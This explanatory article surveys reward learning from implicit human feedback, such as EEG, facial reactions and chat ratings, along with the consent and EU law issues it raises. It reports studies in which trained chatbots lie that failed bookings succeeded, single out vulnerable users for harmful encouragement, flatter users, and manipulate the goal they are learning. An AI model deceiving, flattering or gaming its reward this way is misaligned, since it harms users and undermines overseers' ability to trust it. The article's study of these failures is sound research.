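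The most recent of these studies, *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), recorded EEG from people in a virtual-reality driving simulator as they followed a car that braked without warning. The researchers recruited 32 people but excluded 12, mostly because of motion sickness or a lack of engagement. They looked for a positive peak in the EEG 300 to 500 milliseconds after the braking. This peak is a response to surprising events and grows with mental effort, so it doesn't necessarily show disapproval.

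A small network learned to predict from images of the road whether the peak would be strong or weak. It was right 82 percent of the time, with the two classes equally common. The agent's reward included a penalty of up to 1 for scenes likely to cause a strong response. It also included hand-written penalties of 100 for a collision and 1 for standing almost still, and a reward for keeping a suitable gap. The penalty for standing still matters because a car that never moves would rarely cause a strong response.

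Zhuang and colleagues trained five agents with each method and tested them in a different simulated town. The driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with a deduction for collisions.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With a reward learned from 2,000 comparisons of clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
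| With predicted EEG responses | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

Predicted brain responses clearly helped in the braking task. They did better than clip comparisons, which took three people about ten hours in all, but the difference is small relative to the spread in results. It is also unclear how much the brain data contributed, because a network trained to recognise a braking car just ahead might have produced a similar penalty. The researchers did not test one, and they acknowledge that their predictor is specific to its driving scenario.

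In all three studies, people reacted to their own driving rather than to an agent's, so their reactions reflect how a scene felt to the driver. A live spectator might notice that the agent has found an odd way to get high predicted rewards, but a predictor can't. Training the agent longer doesn't remove the predictor's errors, because a fixed network gives the same wrong output every time it receives the same scene. These errors are likely to be most common in situations with few recorded examples. Experienced drivers seldom get into the situations that an untrained agent meets constantly, so the predictions may be least reliable early in training, when McDuff and Kapoor's declining weight gives them the most influence.

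## Reactions compared with written rewards

A reward predicted from people's recorded reactions works much like a written one, but it doesn't come from a designer's idea of success. The table compares the usual strengths and weaknesses of each source.

| | Written reward | Explicit feedback | Implicit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A measurable definition of success | A way for people to judge what they see | A decoder, or assumptions about what reactions mean |
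| Cost to people | Design time, then almost nothing | Attention for every judgement | Little effort, but some privacy and often a camera or headset |
| Precision | Exact, though possibly about the wrong thing | Clear sign, inconsistent strength | Noisy, and sometimes about something else |
| Long-term consequences | Included if the designer counted them | Included if the person foresees them | Often missing, because people react to what has just happened |
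| Typical failure | The agent exploits a gap between score and aim | People stop, or approve what only looks good | The agent misreads reactions or learns to provoke them |

A chess program rewarded only for winning can still learn that losing its queen early is bad, because the return from an early move includes the reward at the end of the game. A spectator may show no reaction until the game is lost. Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to be less informative than explicit feedback over the same length of time, and recommend using it in addition to deliberate teaching.

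### Behaviour as evidence

These sources have more in common than the table shows. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all kinds of human behaviour as choices. If a person chooses roughly in line with what she wants, whatever she does is evidence about her hidden reward, because she could have done something else.

To use this evidence, a robot needs the set of options C that she chose from. It also needs a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can give a value to a robot's route but not to a button press. In the simplest version, the probability that she chooses option c is

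P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(b))),

where the sum runs over all the options b in C, r is a reward function she might have, and β, as in the pizza-making model, is how consistently she picks the better option. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which reward functions best explain what she did.

Suppose a robot crosses a clean carpet to fetch a cup, and assigns a 50% probability to its owner minding. If she minds, crossing is worth −1 and going round is worth 1. If she doesn't, crossing is worth 1 and going round is worth 0.5 because it takes longer. Let β be 1.

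She presses "punish" when she could have pressed "reward". Jeon and colleagues take "reward" to stand for what the robot did and "punish" to stand for what the person expected it to do, since people judge robots against their expectations. Here "punish" stands for going round, which is what she had expected the robot to do.

Later the robot heads for the carpet again, and she panics and switches it off. She could also have done nothing. Switching it off maps to the robot standing still for the rest of the task, which is worth 0 in either case. Doing nothing maps to the robot crossing the carpet.

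| What she does | Probability if she minds | Probability if she doesn't | Robot's belief that she minds, from this act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses "punish" | 88% | 38% | 70% |
| Switches the robot off | 73% | 27% | 73% |

If the two acts are independent given her preferences, together they raise the robot's belief to 86 percent. She wasn't trying to teach the robot anything when she reached for the switch, but it can learn from that act in the same way.

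The account covers even less direct evidence, such as a carpet with no footprints, which suggests that people have been avoiding it although the robot never saw them do so. A written reward is also evidence. Its designer presumably chose it because it led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, so an agent should trust it less in other situations, such as the lagoon where the racing boat went in circles.

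This approach is weak where the robot has to guess what options the person had. For example, if the owner was in another room, she never chose to let the robot cross. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. They also say their account won't fit every kind of feedback.

Involuntary reactions fit this account badly. People do not choose between wincing and keeping a straight face according to which leads to better robot behaviour, so there is no obvious set of options for the grounding function to translate. An ErrP also depends on surprise, so an unexpectedly good move might produce one, whereas the account assumes that people are more likely to choose options with higher rewards. Modelling the probability of a wince as an exponential and fitting its parameters to recordings would produce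 an ordinary decoder, and the assumption of rational choice would add nothing to it.

Facial expressions may be a partial exception. Cui and colleagues cite research suggesting that people use them to influence one another, so a scowl at a colleague may be something like a choice, even if the person's brain response is involuntary.

### What designers still have to specify

Cui and colleagues point out that people already scowl at robot vacuums and rebuke automatic doors, so learning from these reactions adds no work for users. People also keep reacting after a product is sold, when nobody is being paid to label its behaviour.

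Some goals also cannot be written down in advance because they differ from person to person. Candon told AIhub that she loves to cook and would want a robot to do little more than wash up, while someone who hates cooking might want it to do everything. Even a perfect robot would have to learn this from the person. Candon also doubts that people would keep using a robot if they still had to tell it after three days that the blankets go on the couch.

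Jackson and colleagues, who train the model for the coding tool Cursor, make a similar argument. They find a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer, and learning from real users avoids the errors a simulated user would introduce.

A sceptic could argue that designers have only moved the work of writing a reward to an earlier stage. To use EMPATHIC, they must choose which reactions to record, what the decoder should predict, which people and task to train it on, how to make those people care about the result, and how the agent should behave while they watch. In Robotaxi, the training labels came from a written reward, so the decoder had no labels for complaints about anything that reward left out.

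This is a fair description of the experiments so far, but reactions still keep some of their advantage over written rewards. The designers of Robotaxi specified what reactions to gains and losses look like, but didn't have to specify what a stranger might want from a different machine. If one decoder worked for many people and tasks, a single specification could replace many, though this remains a hope.

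### Inferring a goal or producing a reaction

An agent can treat a smile as evidence of what a person wants or as the goal itself. The Robotaxi bus treated smiles as evidence, so once it had inferred with high confidence that passengers were valuable, it would have kept collecting them even if the observer had stopped smiling.

An agent that receives a penalty for every ErrP, a spectator's brain response to a mistake, can avoid penalties by playing well. It could also reduce them by playing so badly that the spectator stops expecting good moves and her brain responds less to each mistake. In Xu and colleagues' games, the agent also received a reward for winning, which discouraged this. Without that reward, the penalties would not distinguish a good player from one the spectator no longer expected to play well.

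Inferring a goal is safer, but it can also go wrong if the agent acts while it is still learning the goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become whatever a parent recommends. The child would get a reward of 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns the same goal whichever one it asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest eventual reward will ask the mother, and so chooses the goal while appearing to learn it.

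Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal the agent learns depends only on facts about the world and not on the agent's own actions. A process can fail this test even if the agent's actions make no difference on average. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50 percent chance that the reward will be for a white win, but the agent will swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

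*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one proposed remedy, in which the agent pursues the goal it would have learned if it had followed a known safe policy. The agent would then gain nothing by charming or frightening the people watching it. This approach requires estimating how people would have reacted to behaviour they never saw, which is difficult.

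All this assumes that people's preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that under this assumption, a system can be rewarded for changing what people want. The paper compares eight ways to define good behavior when preferences can change, and finds that each one either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

### Evidence from language models

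The game experiments can't show how serious this problem is, because a bus on a small grid has far fewer ways to influence its audience than a language model does. Much of the evidence for language models concerns thumbs-up ratings, which are explicit feedback, but training on reactions such as smiles gives a model the same incentive to please people.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In one task the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of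 booking instead.

In another task, users asked for advice about problems such as drug use. Only 2 percent of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved some models' scores on these tests but did not improve their behaviour much.

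The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are.

Meta has tested a milder version on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot using the hearts that people can add to messages. They call hearts implicit feedback. Users tap them on purpose, but often to end a conversation warmly rather than to grade an answer. About one message in 1,000 received a heart.

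The researchers trained a network to predict which messages would get a reaction. They then used its prediction as a reward in the chatbot's training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried three different weights for it. Each version of the chatbot answered at least a million messages from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
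|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. In one example, a retrained chatbot answered a greeting by ending the conversation. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

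The goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts, however. Even if each extra "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, two more per 100 messages would raise the total by only about 2 percent. Most of the 28 percent probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also noticed. Some users may have preferred that tone, but the fall in helpfulness suggests that hearts didn't capture everything that makes an answer good. The researchers had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, so they were still specifying a goal through their choice of signal.

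A similar problem reached ChatGPT's users in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made it flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

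Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The users' approval could hardly have exposed the problem, which was that the model sought approval too much. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

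People sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users of the chatbot Claude had rated. Exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user left a moral judgement or an important personal decision to Claude, received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of the most common type occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

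Some people later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them. Most who acted on false beliefs Claude had confirmed expressed no regret, so waiting longer for their feedback might not have corrected the model. The study did not train a model on these ratings, and people who rate conversations may not be typical.

The most recent experiment comes closest to learning from spontaneous reactions. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a language model to give emotional support to simulated users, with each user's emotional state as the reward. Some users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0 to 50 percent and tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged half of the posters to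 be at fault.

The original model told about 34 percent of the posters who were at fault that they weren't. This rate rose by 3 to 4 points for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of approval-seeking users in the training. It didn't change when there were no such users, so the mix of users caused the increase. Posters gained little by asking the model to say if they were wrong. Across the runs with approval-seeking users, the rate rose by 11 points for posters who asked this and by 13 for those who didn't.

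The model could still tell the two groups of posters apart about as well as before, but it now cleared people in both groups more often. When the researchers told it during training what each user wanted, it mostly favoured those who wanted approval, much as the chatbot had singled out 2 percent of its users. A model that can't identify the people who reward flattery may therefore flatter everybody. The users were again simulated, and the researchers mainly trained one small model.

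According to a mathematical condition given in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training increases flattery if flattering answers are over-represented among the original model's highly rated answers. Developers could check this before training, but they would need a way to recognise flattery without relying on the ratings.

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about real users, who are trying to get work done and are harder to fool than a fixed test. In their coding tool, training on users' responses increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in people's code by 2.28 percent. Flattery affects this signal less than it affects heart reactions, because programmers have a reason to remove code that doesn't work. Even so, the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. The developers discovered this through monitoring and had to change the reward function to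 fix it.

### Consent and the law

A person who doesn't want to train an agent can choose not to press a button, but she can't easily keep her face still, and she can't suppress an ErrP. Agreeing to be recorded therefore gives up more control than agreeing to press a key. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, then use them to infer people's beliefs or make the messages more persuasive.

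Asking for consent can also change how people react. Cui and colleagues debriefed their observers only after the sessions, but the makers of a product that learns for years cannot wait that long to tell its users. Once people know that a machine adapts to their faces, they may deliberately change their expressions to influence it. Cui and colleagues give the example of someone deliberately training a hospital robot to get in other people's way.

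People who react less visibly are at a disadvantage too. Suppose two people share a robot, and one visibly reacts to 60 percent of its mistakes while the other reacts to 10 percent. If the robot adds up the reactions, the first person's wishes count six times as much. Training a separate decoder for each person could reduce this imbalance.

The European Union already bans some uses of this technology. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces and voices, and also applies during recruitment and probation, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition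 systems in workplaces*.

Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that the European Commission's guidelines count inferring happiness from a smile as emotion recognition, but not detecting the smile itself. A factory robot that pauses whenever a worker frowns might therefore be legal, but might not be if it also concludes that she is annoyed. A decoder like Robotaxi's is harder to classify because it turns facial movements into a reward without naming an emotion. But the Act's recitals list surprise and satisfaction as emotions, so a company could not safely assume that calling the output a "reward" avoids the ban.

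The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, kept this ban and added new prohibitions to Article 5, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including biometric ones. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027.

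A separate rule, Article 50, requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which would cover most of the game experiments. A company that sold a household robot with the same decoder in Europe would not be exempt.
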